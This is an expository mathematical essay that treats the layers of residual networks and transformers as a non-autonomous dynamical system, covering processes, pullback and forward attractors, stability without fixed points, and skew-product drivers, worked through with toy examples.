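# Non-autonomous dynamical systems theory and deep residual networks

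## Residual networks as sequences of different maps

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing the input. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have this form. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a correction to every token's vector, which is called the token's residual stream.

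Dynamical systems theory, a branch of mathematics, studies how a state changes when a rule acts on it at each step. A stack of layers fits that description if we treat the layer number as time. But the theory's best-known results assume the same rule at every step, while each layer in a standard transformer has its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and therefore its own rule.

### The update and the state

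Write $x_l$ for the state on entering layer $l$. A stack of $L$ layers then computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l), \qquad l = 0, 1, \dots, L-1,$$

where $f_l$ is the correction that layer $l$ adds. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the transformer in just this way. Its correction has two working parts. Attention forms, for each token, a weighted average of transformed vectors from other tokens and from the token itself, with weights that depend on the vectors, so it moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that acts on each token separately. Strictly speaking, each part adds its own correction, attention first and the MLP second, and $f_l$ lumps the two together.

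Normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Many models apply it inside $f_l$, where it rescales the inputs to attention and the MLP but not the running sum. *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (Li and Altafini, 2026) instead applies it to the whole sum. The layer still maps one state to the next, but the new state is no longer the old state plus a correction.

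The state consists of the vectors of all the tokens, because attention makes each token's next vector depend on the others. With $N$ tokens and vectors of length $d$, the state is a table of $N \times d$ numbers. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and vectors of length 768, it is a single point in a space of 768,000 dimensions. In a language model that generates text from left to right, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the first ten tokens form a system of their own, but the tenth alone does not. Longer prompts have state spaces with more dimensions, and one trained model therefore defines a separate system for each prompt length.

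### One map or many

A map assigns to each state exactly one next state. The map of layer $l$ is $F_l(x) = x + f_l(x)$. The orbit of a starting state is the sequence of states that the maps produce from it. A fixed point of a map is a state that the map leaves unchanged, so the fixed points of $F_l$ are the states where the correction $f_l(x)$ is zero.

A system is autonomous if every step uses the same map $F$, and non-autonomous if the map depends on the step. An attractor of an autonomous system is, roughly, a closed and bounded set that $F$ maps onto itself and that orbits starting in any bounded region approach as the number of steps grows. For example, the attractor of the map $x \mapsto x/2$ on the real numbers is the single point 0.

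Both kinds exist among neural networks. In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, Liao and Poggio (2016) pointed out that a residual network whose layers all share one set of weights is a recurrent network, since it applies the same block repeatedly, and that an ordinary residual network is the time-varying counterpart. They also trained small image classifiers with shared weights, which kept most of the accuracy of the unshared versions. Among transformers, ALBERT (a variant of the language model BERT) uses the same weights in every layer. Li and Altafini note that nearly all other transformers have different weights in each layer.

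An autonomous system needs one number to describe a stretch of computation, the count of steps. With unshared layers one has to know where the stretch starts and where it ends. For $m \le n$, let $\Phi(n, m)$ be the map that carries the state at step $m$ to the state at step $n$:

$$\Phi(n, m) = F_{n-1} \circ \cdots \circ F_{m+1} \circ F_m, \qquad \Phi(m, m) = \text{identity}.$$

These maps obey the composition rule $\Phi(n, m) = \Phi(n, k) \circ \Phi(k, m)$ whenever $m \le k \le n$, so stopping at an intermediate layer and continuing from there gives the same result. The two-index family is a process. *Asymptotic behavior for a class of non autonomous non local problems* (2013) gives the condition for a process to be autonomous, which in the present notation is $\Phi(n, m) = \Phi(n - m, 0)$ for all $m \le n$. Each map then depends only on the difference between its indices. Twelve layers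 yield 12 maps from one step to a later one if they are shared, and up to 78 if they are not.

A network with three layers and a single number as its state is enough to see the condition fail.

| Layer $l$ | Correction $f_l(x)$ | Map $F_l(x)$ | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-x/2$ | $x/2$ | 0 |
| 1 | $1 - x/2$ | $x/2 + 1$ | 2 |
| 2 | $x$ | $2x$ | 0 |

The first two layers together give $\Phi(2, 0)(x) = x/4 + 1$, and the last two give $\Phi(3, 1)(x) = x + 2$. Although both stretches are two layers long, the first takes the starting value 4 to 2, and the second takes it to 6. The first also divides the distance between any two starting values by four, while the second leaves it unchanged. If all three layers used the map of layer 1, both stretches would give $x/4 + 3/2$.

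### What happens to fixed points

The same toy network shows why fixed points lose their usual role. Layer 1 fixes 2, but layer 2 doubles it to 4. Layers 0 and 2 both fix 0, but layer 1 moves it to 1. *Nonautonomous Riccati difference equation with real k-periodic (k≥1) coefficients* (2016) defines an equilibrium of the whole system as a state that every map fixes, and this network has none. The three layers taken as one block do have a fixed point, since $\Phi(3, 0)(x) = x/2 + 2$ returns 4 to 4, passing through 2 after layer 0 and again after layer 1. But no individual layer fixes 4, and the block's fixed point would matter for long-run behavior only if the block's output were fed back in as its input.

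The example is not a contrived one. A common fixed point requires all the corrections $f_0, \dots, f_{L-1}$ to vanish at the same state, so a stack of 12 layers imposes twelve times as many equations as there are unknowns. Pötzsche (2011), in *Bifurcations in Nonautonomous Dynamical Systems*, makes the general statement: non-autonomous systems generically (that is, apart from exceptional cases) have no equilibria, and the sequence of fixed points of the individual maps is normally not an orbit. His illustration is the equation

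$$x_{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{2} x_k + \lambda b_k,$$

with a fixed number $\lambda$ and a bounded sequence $b_k$ that changes from step to step. The map at step $k$ has its fixed point at $2\lambda b_k$. If the steps extend back without end, exactly one orbit stays bounded over the whole of time, and its value at step $k$ is $\lambda$ times the sum of all earlier $b$'s, each weighted half as much as the one after it. All other orbits converge to this one. Suppose that $b_k$ alternates between $+1$ and $-1$, and take $\lambda = 1$. The fixed points then jump between $+2$ and $-2$, while the bounded orbit alternates between $+2/3$ and $-2/3$ and is always on the opposite side of zero from the fixed point of the map about to act on it. Every map pulls the state toward its own fixed point, and the state never gets close to any of them.

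Li and Altafini found something similar in real transformers. They compared attention's effect on token vectors with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the same matrix and rescales it until it points along the matrix's principal eigenvector. For this comparison, they left out the MLP and rescaled the token vectors to unit length. In ALBERT, with these simplifications, the tokens lined up with the principal eigenvector of the one matrix shared by all layers (or, in some variants, with a plane). In GPT-2, GPT-Neo and BERT, each layer has a different matrix. In nearly all layers, the tokens tilted on average toward that layer's own direction, but the alignment stayed weak. Perfect alignment is impossible when the direction changes at every layer. Li and Altafini also attribute the weak alignment to the largest eigenvalue in these models being barely larger than the next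 one.

### Stability without fixed points

The standard test of stability is also hard to apply without fixed points. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a map's output responds to a very small change in its input. For a residual layer, the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the matrix of derivatives of $f_l$. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack is the product of the layers' Jacobians, each evaluated at the state the orbit has reached. In the three-layer example, the factors are ½, ½ and 2, and the product is ½. At a fixed point of an autonomous system, every factor is the same matrix, and small disturbances die out if all its eigenvalues are below one in absolute value.

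Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this test to each layer of a residual network, requiring that no eigenvalue of the layer's Jacobian exceed one in size. For the differential equation behind their network, they also required the weights to change slowly enough with depth. Without this second condition, a network can pass the eigenvalue test and still be unstable. Take two linear layers that act on pairs of numbers, one sending $(a, b)$ to $(2b, 0)$ and the other sending $(a, b)$ to $(0, 2a)$. Both matrices have only zero as an eigenvalue, so each passes the test, and either one applied twice in a row gives zero. Applied in alternation, they take $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$ and then to $(0, 4)$, a fourfold growth every two layers. Pötzsche states that eigenvalues give no meaningful information about stability in the non-autonomous case. Haber and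 Ruthotto showed features spreading apart, collapsing or rotating depending on the eigenvalues, but they used networks of ten identical layers, which is the autonomous case.

### Why "attractor" needs a new definition

Under the old definition of an attractor, every layer would have to map a single set onto itself. This condition is nearly as strong as requiring a common fixed point, and there is no reason to expect a trained network to satisfy it. The survey *Attractors. Then and now* (2022) compares two alternatives from the literature. One lets the attractor change with time. The other enlarges the state until the system becomes autonomous, then looks for a set that does not depend on time.

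*Limitations of pullback attractors for processes* (Kloeden, Pötzsche and Rasmussen, 2011) defines an attractor for time-dependent systems as a family of bounded, closed sets $A_k$, one for each step, such that $F_k(A_k) = A_{k+1}$. Each map carries the current set onto the next, as the maps in Pötzsche's example carry the bounded orbit along. The family must also attract other states, which can be defined in two ways. One is to fix the starting step and follow the orbit into the future, and the other, pullback attraction, is to fix the present step and move the start ever further into the past. The two are equivalent in an autonomous system, where only the number of elapsed steps matters, but they can disagree in a non-autonomous system.

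### How depth came to be read as time

The idea of treating layers as time steps is older than the transformer. Weinan E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, cites forerunners from the late 1980s, including LeCun. E proposed treating the residual update as a step-by-step approximation to a differential equation that runs from time 0 to a fixed time $T$, and training as the search for weights that make the resulting input-to-output map fit the data. This gave a reason for the earlier experimental finding that networks with hundreds of layers train most easily when the skip connection passes the state on unchanged. Each layer's Jacobian then stays close to the identity, which keeps signals from exploding or dying out.

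Haber and Ruthotto used the same equation in the same year to design architectures that would stay stable at any depth. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to specify the rate of change directly, along with a numerical solver that set the number of steps. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, their model had an error rate of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for a similar residual network that had about three times as many parameters.

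The differential equation is an idealization. Li, Lin and Shen (2019), in *Deep Learning via Dynamical Systems*, note that the match becomes precise only if one multiplies every correction by a small step size. Trained networks contain no such factor, though they cite measurements in which the corrections were small. The process $\Phi(n, m)$ describes the layers as they are, without this idealization.

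These papers mostly study the map from input to output over a finite stretch of time. E wrote that the object of interest was the representation of the data, not the dynamical system for its own sake, and called behavior at large times a notoriously difficult problem. Much of non-autonomous theory is about that behavior. Both forms of attraction are defined by limits, one as the final time goes to infinity and the other as the starting time goes to minus infinity.

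A trained transformer has a finite number of layers, usually 6 to about 100 according to Farid, and applies each layer's map once. Generating text runs the stack again for every new token, but each run starts at layer 0 from the tokens' initial vectors, so repetition adds no depth. Farid concludes that attractors and long-run growth rates must be replaced by finite-time versions, such as the average growth per layer of a small disturbance over a stated number of layers.

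How much such a replacement preserves depends on how fast states converge. If every layer halves the distance between two states, 12 layers leave 1/4096 of it, and the infinite-depth limit closely approximates the output. If every layer shrinks the distance by 1%, 12 layers leave 89% of it and 100 layers still leave 37%. Both systems have the same attractor, a single point, so we need to check whether each notion in the theory still distinguishes these two networks when the computation ends at layer 12 or layer 100.

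## Pullback and forward attractors, and why a finite stack of layers does not determine them

Forward and pullback attraction use the same maps $\Phi(n, m)$ but differ in which index tends to infinity. Defining them exactly requires a distance between sets. For bounded sets $A$ and $B$, let $\operatorname{dist}(A, B)$ be the greatest distance from a point of $A$ to the nearest point of $B$. The order of $A$ and $B$ matters, because the distance is zero whenever $A$ lies inside $B$, however large $B$ is.

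As in the previous section, take a family of non-empty compact sets $A_n$ with $F_n(A_n) = A_{n+1}$. (For states made of finitely many numbers, compact means closed and bounded.) The family is a forward attractor if, for every starting step $m$ and every bounded set $D$ of starting states,

$$\operatorname{dist}\big(\Phi(n, m)(D),\, A_n\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

It is a pullback attractor if, for every present step $n$ and every bounded set $D$,

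$$\operatorname{dist}\big(\Phi(n, m)(D),\, A_n\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } m \to -\infty.$$

Huynh, Kloeden and Pötzsche (2020), in *Forward and Pullback Dynamics of Nonautonomous Integrodifference Equations*, call the forward limit a moving target problem and the pullback limit a fixed target problem. In the forward limit, $A_n$ changes while the states approach it. In the pullback limit, the set stays fixed, and starting progressively earlier gives better approximations of it. *Theory of Input Driven Dynamical Systems*, a tutorial on attractors for machine learning researchers by Manjunath, Tiňo and Jaeger, traces the pullback idea to work on random systems in the mid-1990s.

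### When a pullback attractor exists

A pullback attractor exists if the maps confine the states. Call a compact set $B$ absorbing if, for each step $n$ and each bounded set $D$, the image $\Phi(n, m)(D)$ lies inside $B$ once the start $m$ is early enough. Call $B$ positively invariant if no map takes a state out of it, so that $F_n(B) \subseteq B$ for all $n$. The standard theorem stands in a textbook by Kloeden and Rasmussen, in *Nonautonomous Dynamical Systems*, and Janson and Kloeden (2018), in *Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields*, restate it. A process with a positively invariant absorbing set $B$ has a unique pullback attractor, made up of the sets

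$$A_n = \bigcap_{m < n} \Phi(n, m)(B).$$

Starting one step earlier cannot enlarge the image of $B$, because $\Phi(n, m-1)(B) = \Phi(n, m)(F_{m-1}(B))$ and $F_{m-1}(B)$ lies inside $B$. The images therefore form a nested sequence of non-empty compact sets, so their intersection is non-empty. Any other bounded set eventually enters $B$, and its later images lie inside those of $B$, so the intersection attracts that set too. If every map is $x \mapsto x/2$ and $B = [-1, 1]$, the images are $[-1/2, 1/2]$, $[-1/4, 1/4]$ and so on, and only 0 belongs to all of them.

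Kloeden and colleagues also describe these sets in terms of entire orbits, which have a value at every step, however early. A state belongs to $A_n$ exactly if some bounded entire orbit passes through it at step $n$. One direction has a short proof. The values of a bounded entire orbit form a bounded set $D$, and $\Phi(n, m)(D)$ contains the orbit's value at step $n$ however early $m$ is, so by pullback attraction that value must lie in $A_n$. A 12-layer network has only finitely many steps, so none of its states has the infinitely long bounded history that membership requires.

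### Where the two kinds of attraction disagree

The equation $x_{n+1} = a_n x_n$ on the real line is enough to distinguish pullback attractors from forward attractors. Kloeden and colleagues treat the case where $a_n$ switches once, at step 0, between two general values. Here the values are 1/2 and 2, and the state starts at $x$ at step $-j$, $j$ steps before the switch.

| Factor before step 0 | Factor from step 0 on | State at step $n \ge 0$ | Does {0} attract in the pullback sense? | Does {0} attract forward? |
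|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | $2^{\,n-j}x$ | Yes | No |
| 2 | 1/2 | $2^{\,j-n}x$ | No | Yes |

In the first row, every state goes to 0 as $j$ grows with $n$ fixed, but every state except 0 goes to infinity as $n$ grows with $j$ fixed. The doubling after step 0 does not affect the pullback limit, since a finite number of doublings cannot undo an unlimited number of halvings. In the second row the two limits are swapped, and there is no pullback attractor because the image of $[-1, 1]$ at a fixed step grows without bound as the start moves back.

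The second row also shows that forward attractors need not be unique. For any number $\gamma$, the sequence $\gamma\, 2^{-|n|}$ is an entire orbit. Every other orbit converges to it because both tend to 0, so each such sequence is a forward attractor by itself.

The uniqueness of pullback attractors depends on a condition in the definition by Kloeden and colleagues, that all the sets $A_n$ lie in one bounded region. Without it, the first row has many pullback attractors. The sequence $\gamma\, 2^{|n|}$ is an entire orbit of that system, and the two-point sets $\{0, \gamma\, 2^{|n|}\}$ satisfy the rest of the definition, since states need only come close to some point of each set. The condition concerns the infinite past and future, and it excludes nothing in a finite stack because any finite list of compact sets lies in a bounded region.

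Confining the states guarantees a pullback attractor but not a forward one. Kloeden and colleagues study

$$x_{n+1} = \frac{\lambda_n x_n}{1 + |x_n|},$$

with one value of $\lambda_n$ before step 0 and its inverse afterwards. Let the values be 2/3 and 3/2. Every map sends the whole line into the interval from $-3/2$ to $3/2$, so that interval absorbs everything in one step and the existence theorem applies. The pullback attractor is {0}. From step 0 on, however, positive states converge to 1/2 and negative states to $-1/2$. Neither limit can belong to an attractor of either kind, because neither has an infinite past. Tracing 1/2 back from step 0 gives 3 at the step before, and no earlier state maps to 3, since the earlier maps only produce values below 2/3. The one entire orbit is 0, which does not attract forward, so the system has no forward attractor.

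For systems with a first step, Janson and Kloeden use the forward attracting set instead. It contains all limit points of orbits as $n$ grows, whatever their starting step, and it exists whenever there is a compact, positively invariant absorbing set. In the example it is the interval from $-1/2$ to $1/2$. Unlike an attractor, it need not be invariant. Its definition requires no layers before the first, which suits a network, but it does require infinitely many later layers.

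### How much of the start remains

Both kinds of attraction hold together if the maps contract at a fixed rate. The equation $x_{n+1} = a x_n + b_n$, with $0 < a < 1$ and a bounded sequence $b_n$, generalizes Pötzsche's example from the previous section, where $a$ was 1/2. Applying it repeatedly from step $m$ gives

$$x_n = a^{\,n-m} x_m + \sum_{k=m}^{n-1} a^{\,n-1-k}\, b_k.$$

As $m \to -\infty$, the first term vanishes and the sum runs over the whole past:

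$$x_n^* = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} a^i\, b_{n-1-i}.$$

As in that example, this is the only bounded entire orbit, so the pullback attractor at step $n$ is the single point $x_n^*$. Any other orbit differs from it by $x_n - x_n^* = a^{\,n-m}(x_m - x_m^*)$, which also tends to 0 as $n \to \infty$.

In a stack of $L$ layers, a share $a^L$ of the starting difference remains at the output. For $a = 0.9$, that is 28% after 12 layers and 0.003% after 100. The same share measures how much of $x_L^*$ comes from imaginary layers before the input. If every $b_n$ equals 1, then $x_L^* = 10$ at any depth. With 12 layers, the real layers contribute about 7.2 and the imaginary ones 2.8. With 100 layers, the imaginary ones contribute less than 0.0003. The formula for $x_L^*$ is the same at both depths, but it describes the output of the real layers only in the deeper stack.

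### Any stack can have any past

Janson and Kloeden encountered the problem of a missing past in a brain model whose rule of motion changes with time from some starting moment. They proposed an artificial past in which the system follows the rule that holds at the start, unchanged for all earlier time. If that frozen system has an attractor $A^*$, the pullback attractor is $A^*$ up to the start, and at each later time it is the image of $A^*$ under the real dynamics.

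The closest equivalent for a network is to put infinitely many copies of layer 0 before the stack. In the three-layer example of the previous section, layer 0 halves the state, so the state settles at 0 in this invented past, and the three real layers then take 0 to 2. Copies of layer 1 would be an equally valid choice, but with them the state settles at 2, and the stack takes 2 to 3. Copies of layer 2, which doubles the state, leave no pullback attractor. Janson and Kloeden could interpret their frozen rule as the system's initial memories, but the weights of a trained network give no reason to prefer one of these pasts.

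In fact, a suitable past can turn any trajectory of the stack into its pullback attractor. The argument is elementary and uses only the definitions. Choose any state $p$, and put infinitely many copies of the layer

$$x \mapsto p + \frac{x - p}{2}$$

before layer 0. Each copy halves the distance to $p$, so a state $x$ that enters $j$ steps before layer 0 arrives there at $p + 2^{-j}(x - p)$. As $j$ grows, the image of any bounded set shrinks to the point $p$. The real layers are continuous, so the image at layer $n$ shrinks to $\Phi(n, 0)(p)$. The pullback attractor is therefore $p$ before layer 0 and the trajectory of $p$ from then on. If $p$ is the initial state of some prompt, the "attractor" is the sequence of states that the network computes for that prompt.

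The invented layers can also draw states toward a set instead of a single point. Let $K$ be a convex (containing the straight line between any two of its points) and compact set, such as a ball, and let each invented layer move a state halfway to the nearest point of $K$. States inside $K$ do not move and all others approach it, so the attractor at the output is $\Phi(L, 0)(K)$. One could choose a $K$ that contains every initial state that prompts of a given length can produce. The attractor is then the set of outputs for starting states in $K$, which one could compute from $K$ and the stack without the invented layers.

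A finite stack also does not determine forward attractors, because they depend on the layers that come after it. If we append infinitely many layers that each halve the distance to a fixed point, all trajectories converge, so every trajectory is a forward attractor. If the appended layers instead double that distance, and the original stack sends different inputs to different outputs, no forward attractor exists.

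### Independence from the past costs the input

Strong contraction removes the ambiguity, since the choice of $p$ then hardly matters at the output. But contraction has a price, and for a given region $R$ of starting states one can say exactly what it is. Define the spread

$$S = \sup_{p,\, q \in R} \big\| \Phi(L, 0)(p) - \Phi(L, 0)(q) \big\|.$$

If $p$ and $q$ are the points at which two invented pasts settle, $S$ is the furthest that the choice between those pasts can move the attractor at layer $L$. If $p$ and $q$ are two inputs, $S$ is also the largest difference that the choice of input can make to the output. The stack therefore determines its pullback attractor only to the extent that its output does not depend on its input. If each layer contracts distances by a factor of 0.9, 28% of both dependences remains after 12 layers and almost none after 100.

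States can be close together and still carry information about the inputs. In exact arithmetic, a stack that halves every distance sends different inputs to different outputs at any depth, and later computation could magnify the differences. In practice, the information is lost once the differences fall below the network's numerical precision or below what its final readout can detect. A language model has to give different predictions for different prompts, so its stack cannot shrink all differences between states that far.

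There is a good reply to this dilemma, which is that a stack can contract in some directions and not in others. Take states $(u, v)$ and the layer

$$(u, v) \mapsto \left(u,\; v + \frac{u - v}{2}\right).$$

This layer leaves $u$ unchanged and halves the difference $v - u$. After 12 such layers, only 1/4096 of that difference remains, which brings the state very close to the line $v = u$, at a position set by the starting value of $u$. Two invented pasts with different values of $u$ therefore give two different attractors, both close to that line.

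In higher dimensions and with changing layers, the line becomes a curved surface, called an attractive invariant manifold, that may move from layer to layer. Pötzsche studied these manifolds for non-autonomous difference equations, with absorption in the pullback sense. Theorems of this type reduce the dynamics to the manifold on the whole absorbing set, not just in a small neighborhood.

For a finite stack, the reply works if the contraction across the surface is strong enough for the number of layers. In the example, any curve $v = g(u)$ at layer 0 reaches the line with an error of $(g(u) - u)/4096$, so there is no need to know what came before. If each layer multiplied $v - u$ by 0.9 instead, 28% of the error would remain after 12 layers, and the position of the surface would depend on the invented past. The reply therefore supports a statement about rates over a given number of layers,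 which requires neither of the two limits. It also means that the attractor no longer describes the network's state, because the layers do not determine the part of the state that distinguishes one prompt from another.

### Do transformers meet the theorem's conditions?

Even if we accept an invented sequence of layers before the first one, the existence theorem for pullback attractors still requires a compact absorbing set, which the usual transformer design does not guarantee.

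Most current language models apply normalization inside $f_l$, which is called the pre-norm design. It keeps the inputs to attention and the MLP within a bounded region, and both are continuous functions with fixed weights, so there is a number $b_l$ that the length of the correction $f_l(x)$ never exceeds. Huynh and colleagues give a test for absorbing sets that applies to bounds of the form

$$\|F_n(x)\| \le a_n \|x\| + b_n.$$

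If the product of the factors $a_n$ tends to 0 as it extends further into the past, and a weighted sum of the $b_n$ stays finite, then a ball of computable radius absorbs all bounded sets. For a pre-norm layer, the bound on the correction gives $a_n = 1$, so the product is always 1 and the test is inconclusive.

One-dimensional examples show that, for the same architecture, the weights can decide whether an absorbing set exists. Let the state be a single number $x$, normalized to $x/\sqrt{x^2 + 1}$, and let each layer add $w$ times the normalized state to $x$, where $w$ is a weight. (The 1 under the root stands in for the small constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero.) If $w = -1$ in every layer, all states move toward 0, by almost 1 per layer when they are large, and {0} is the attractor. If $w = 1$ in every layer, all states except 0 move away without limit. Even for $w =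 -1$, absorption is slow. A state that starts at 1,000 is still at about 988 after 12 layers. The theorem sets no limit on the number of steps absorption can take, and here it takes around a thousand.

Because its correction is bounded, every pre-norm layer is onto, meaning that it can output any state if it receives the right one. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous map of a ball into itself has a fixed point. For any target state $y$, the map $x \mapsto y - f_l(x)$ sends a ball of radius $b_l$ around $y$ into itself, so it has a fixed point $x$, which satisfies $x + f_l(x) = y$. The skip connection thus removes a confinement that Manjunath and colleagues note in recurrent networks with a sigmoid, a function that squashes its input into a bounded interval and so confines the network's states at every step.

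The situation changes if the state space itself is compact. In the simplified networks of Li and Altafini, every layer rescales each token's vector to length 1, so the state is a point on a product of spheres. The whole space $X$ then serves as the absorbing set and the theorem applies automatically. Manjunath and colleagues call the resulting sets

$$X_n = \bigcap_{m < n} \Phi(n, m)(X)$$

the natural association of the process. They contain every entire orbit and nothing else. But if every map is onto, each image $\Phi(n, m)(X)$ is the whole space, and so is $X_n$. The attractor exists and tells us nothing.

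Layers on the sphere are onto under the mild condition that the correction to each token's vector is always shorter than 1, the length of the vector itself. One can then scale the correction continuously from zero to its full size, rescaling the result to unit length throughout, without ever dividing by zero. This deforms the identity map into the layer's map. By a standard result in topology, any map of a product of spheres to itself obtained this way is onto. So for layers with corrections this small, the global pullback attractor on the sphere is the entire sphere for each token, whatever the learned weights are.

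Manjunath and colleagues therefore recommend local attractors, which need only attract states that start within some small distance of them. Their example uses the interval $[0, 1]$ and alternates between two maps, $x \mapsto 1 - x^2$ at even steps and $x \mapsto x^2$ at odd steps. Both maps are onto, so the global attractor is the whole interval. But two particular orbits attract their surroundings. One repeats the values 0, 1, 1, 0 from step 0 onwards and the other repeats 1, 0, 0, 1, and a direct check shows that every other orbit except one approaches one of the two. (The tutorial gives the second sequence as the first shifted by one step, but the maps require a shift of two.)

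Pullback and forward attractors can differ even when they only have to attract nearby states. In another of the tutorial's examples on $[0, 1]$, the map is $\sqrt{x}$ before step 0 and $x^2$ afterwards. Under the tutorial's own definitions, {1} is the local pullback attractor, because repeated square roots drive nearby states toward 1, and {0} is the local forward attractor. The tutorial prints these two labels the wrong way round.

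Contraction toward local attractors can also preserve information. Suppose every layer of a network adds the correction $(x - x^3)/2$ to a state between $-1$ and 1. The points $-1$ and 1 both attract. Starting values of 0.1 and 0.9 both end within a billionth of 1 after 12 layers, and $-0.1$ ends equally close to $-1$. The stack erases the size of the input but keeps its sign. An invented past that settles at 0.1 would produce one pullback attractor and a past that settles at $-0.1$ would produce another, but the 12 layers alone determine how the inputs divide into two groups.

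## Skew-product systems and the choice of what drives the layers

An alternative to letting the attractor change with time is to enlarge the state so that a single map governs the whole system. The enlarged state consists of the original state and a driver, which evolves by itself and determines which map acts on the original state next. This combined system is called a skew product. Several parts of a network could serve as the driver, and the usefulness of the construction depends almost entirely on which one we choose.

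### The driver and the combined map

Let $P$ be the set of driver states, and let $\theta: P \to P$ advance the driver by one step. If the driver is at $p$ and the state is $x$, the next state is $F(p, x)$. Write $\varphi(n, p, x)$ for the state after $n$ steps, so that

$$\varphi(0, p, x) = x, \qquad \varphi(n+1, p, x) = F\big(\theta^n p,\ \varphi(n, p, x)\big).$$

These maps form a cocycle, which means that they satisfy the cocycle property

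$$\varphi(m+n, p, x) = \varphi\big(n,\ \theta^m p,\ \varphi(m, p, x)\big).$$

Running $m$ steps and then $n$ more gives the same result as running $m + n$ steps, as long as the second run starts from the driver's position after the first $m$ steps. The combined map $\Pi(p, x) = (\theta p, F(p, x))$ is the same at every step, so the system of pairs is autonomous.

The simplest driver for a network is a layer counter, with $\theta(p) = p + 1$. In the three-layer example from the first section, the maps are $x/2$, $x/2 + 1$ and $2x$, and all three together give $\varphi(3, 0, x) = x/2 + 2$. If we stop after one layer, the state is $x/2$ and the counter is at 1. Running the remaining two layers from there gives $x/2 + 2$ again. If we stop after two layers, the state is $x/4 + 1$, and the last layer doubles it to the same value. If we stopped after one layer but didn't advance the counter, we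 would run layers 0 and 1 on $x/2$ and get $x/8 + 1$ instead of $x/2 + 2$.

With this driver, $\varphi(n, m, x)$ is $\Phi(m+n, m)(x)$, and the cocycle property is the composition rule of a process in different notation, so the skew-product form does not yet add anything.

### What a compact driver provides

The skew-product form lets us apply theorems about autonomous systems, most of which require some compactness. Suppose that $P$ is compact, that $\theta$ is continuous with a continuous inverse, and that $F$ is continuous. Suppose also that some compact set of states absorbs every bounded set within a number of steps that does not depend on the driver's starting position. By the standard existence theorem, the combined map then has a global attractor in the autonomous sense, a compact set of pairs $(p, x)$. For each $p$, let $A_p$ be the set of states $x$ for which $(p, x)$ belongs to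 this attractor. The sets $A_p$ form a pullback attractor, indexed by the driver's position instead of the step.

The combined attractor also gives a forward result, which a pullback attractor alone does not. As $n$ grows, $\varphi(n, p, x)$ approaches the union of all the slices, and the number of steps needed for a given accuracy has a bound that holds for all driver positions. The state need not approach the slice for the driver's current position.

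A layer counter fails the compactness requirement. A compact set of pairs contains only finitely many counter values, and $\Pi$ moves any pair with the largest value out of the set. The combined system therefore has no global attractor. It also has no fixed points or periodic orbits, because the counter never returns to an earlier value. In the three-layer example, the state starts at 4 and returns to 4 after the third layer, but the pairs $(0, 4)$, $(1, 2)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$ are all different.

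The same difficulty arises in continuous time, where the obvious driver is the clock and its base (the set $P$ on which the driver moves) is the real line. Longo, Queirolo and Kuehn (2024), in *On the transition between autonomous and nonautonomous systems*, describe the usual solution for an equation with a time-dependent forcing term, which is to use the forcing function itself as the driver. The base consists of all time shifts of the function and their limits, and advancing the driver by $t$ shifts the function by $t$. If the function is bounded and uniformly continuous, this base is compact. It is a circle for periodic forcing and a torus for quasi-periodic forcing, which combines several unrelated periods.

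If the forcing recurs in a suitable sense, as periodic functions do, the base is also minimal, meaning it contains no smaller closed set in which the driver could stay forever. For almost periodic forcing, long-run averages over the driver are the same from every starting position. Theorems about long-run growth rates often depend on such a property.

### Trained weights as the driver

The closest equivalent for a network is to use the sequence of weights as the driver. Let $P$ be the set of all weight sequences that are infinite in both directions and stay within some fixed bound, and let $\theta$ shift a sequence by one layer. This base is compact if the distance between sequences discounts layers far from the current one. A trained network specifies only $L$ consecutive entries of such a sequence, so we have to supply the rest.

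The long-run behavior depends on what we supply. Here are three ways to continue the three-layer example.

| Layers after the first three | What happens to a starting state $x$ |
|---|---|
| The same three layers, repeated in order | Approaches the cycle 4, 2, 2 |
| Copies of layer 2, which doubles | Grows without limit, unless $x = -4$ |
| Layers with zero correction | Stays at $x/2 + 2$ |

Repeating the three layers in order gives a well-behaved base of three positions, which the driver visits in turn. The global attractor consists of the pairs $(0, 4)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, and the distance to it halves with each pass through the layers. This correctly describes a network that feeds its output back into layer 0, but the original network stops after one pass, when half of the starting distance remains.

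Padding with zero corrections seems more neutral, because it doesn't change the output. If we put such layers both before and after the stack, the shifts of the weight sequence converge to a sequence in which every layer has zero correction. The base is compact, but the driver never returns to the trained weights after passing them. The only recurrent point in the base is the limit sequence, so theorems about long-run behavior describe only layers that leave their input unchanged.

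A theorem that holds for every weight sequence in the base is more useful, since it holds for the trained sequence however we extend it beyond the first and last layers. If every layer with weights in the allowed range multiplies distances by at most $\mu < 1$, then at most a fraction $\mu^L$ of any initial difference remains after $L$ layers. This condition is hard to meet in residual networks. If the allowed range includes weights of zero, it includes a layer that adds no correction and so leaves distances unchanged.

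### Earlier tokens as the driver

Causal attention, in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, contains a driver that nobody has to invent. Let $x_l^i$ be the vector of token $i$ on entering layer $l$. Then

$$x_{l+1}^i = F_l^i\big(x_l^1, \dots, x_l^i\big),$$

so the first $i - 1$ tokens evolve without regard to token $i$. Together with the layer counter, they form its driver. A prompt of $N$ tokens is a chain of such systems, in which each token joins the driver of the next. The cocycle property holds at every layer from the first to the last and needs no continuation. In models such as BERT, where tokens also receive information from later ones, this triangular structure is absent.

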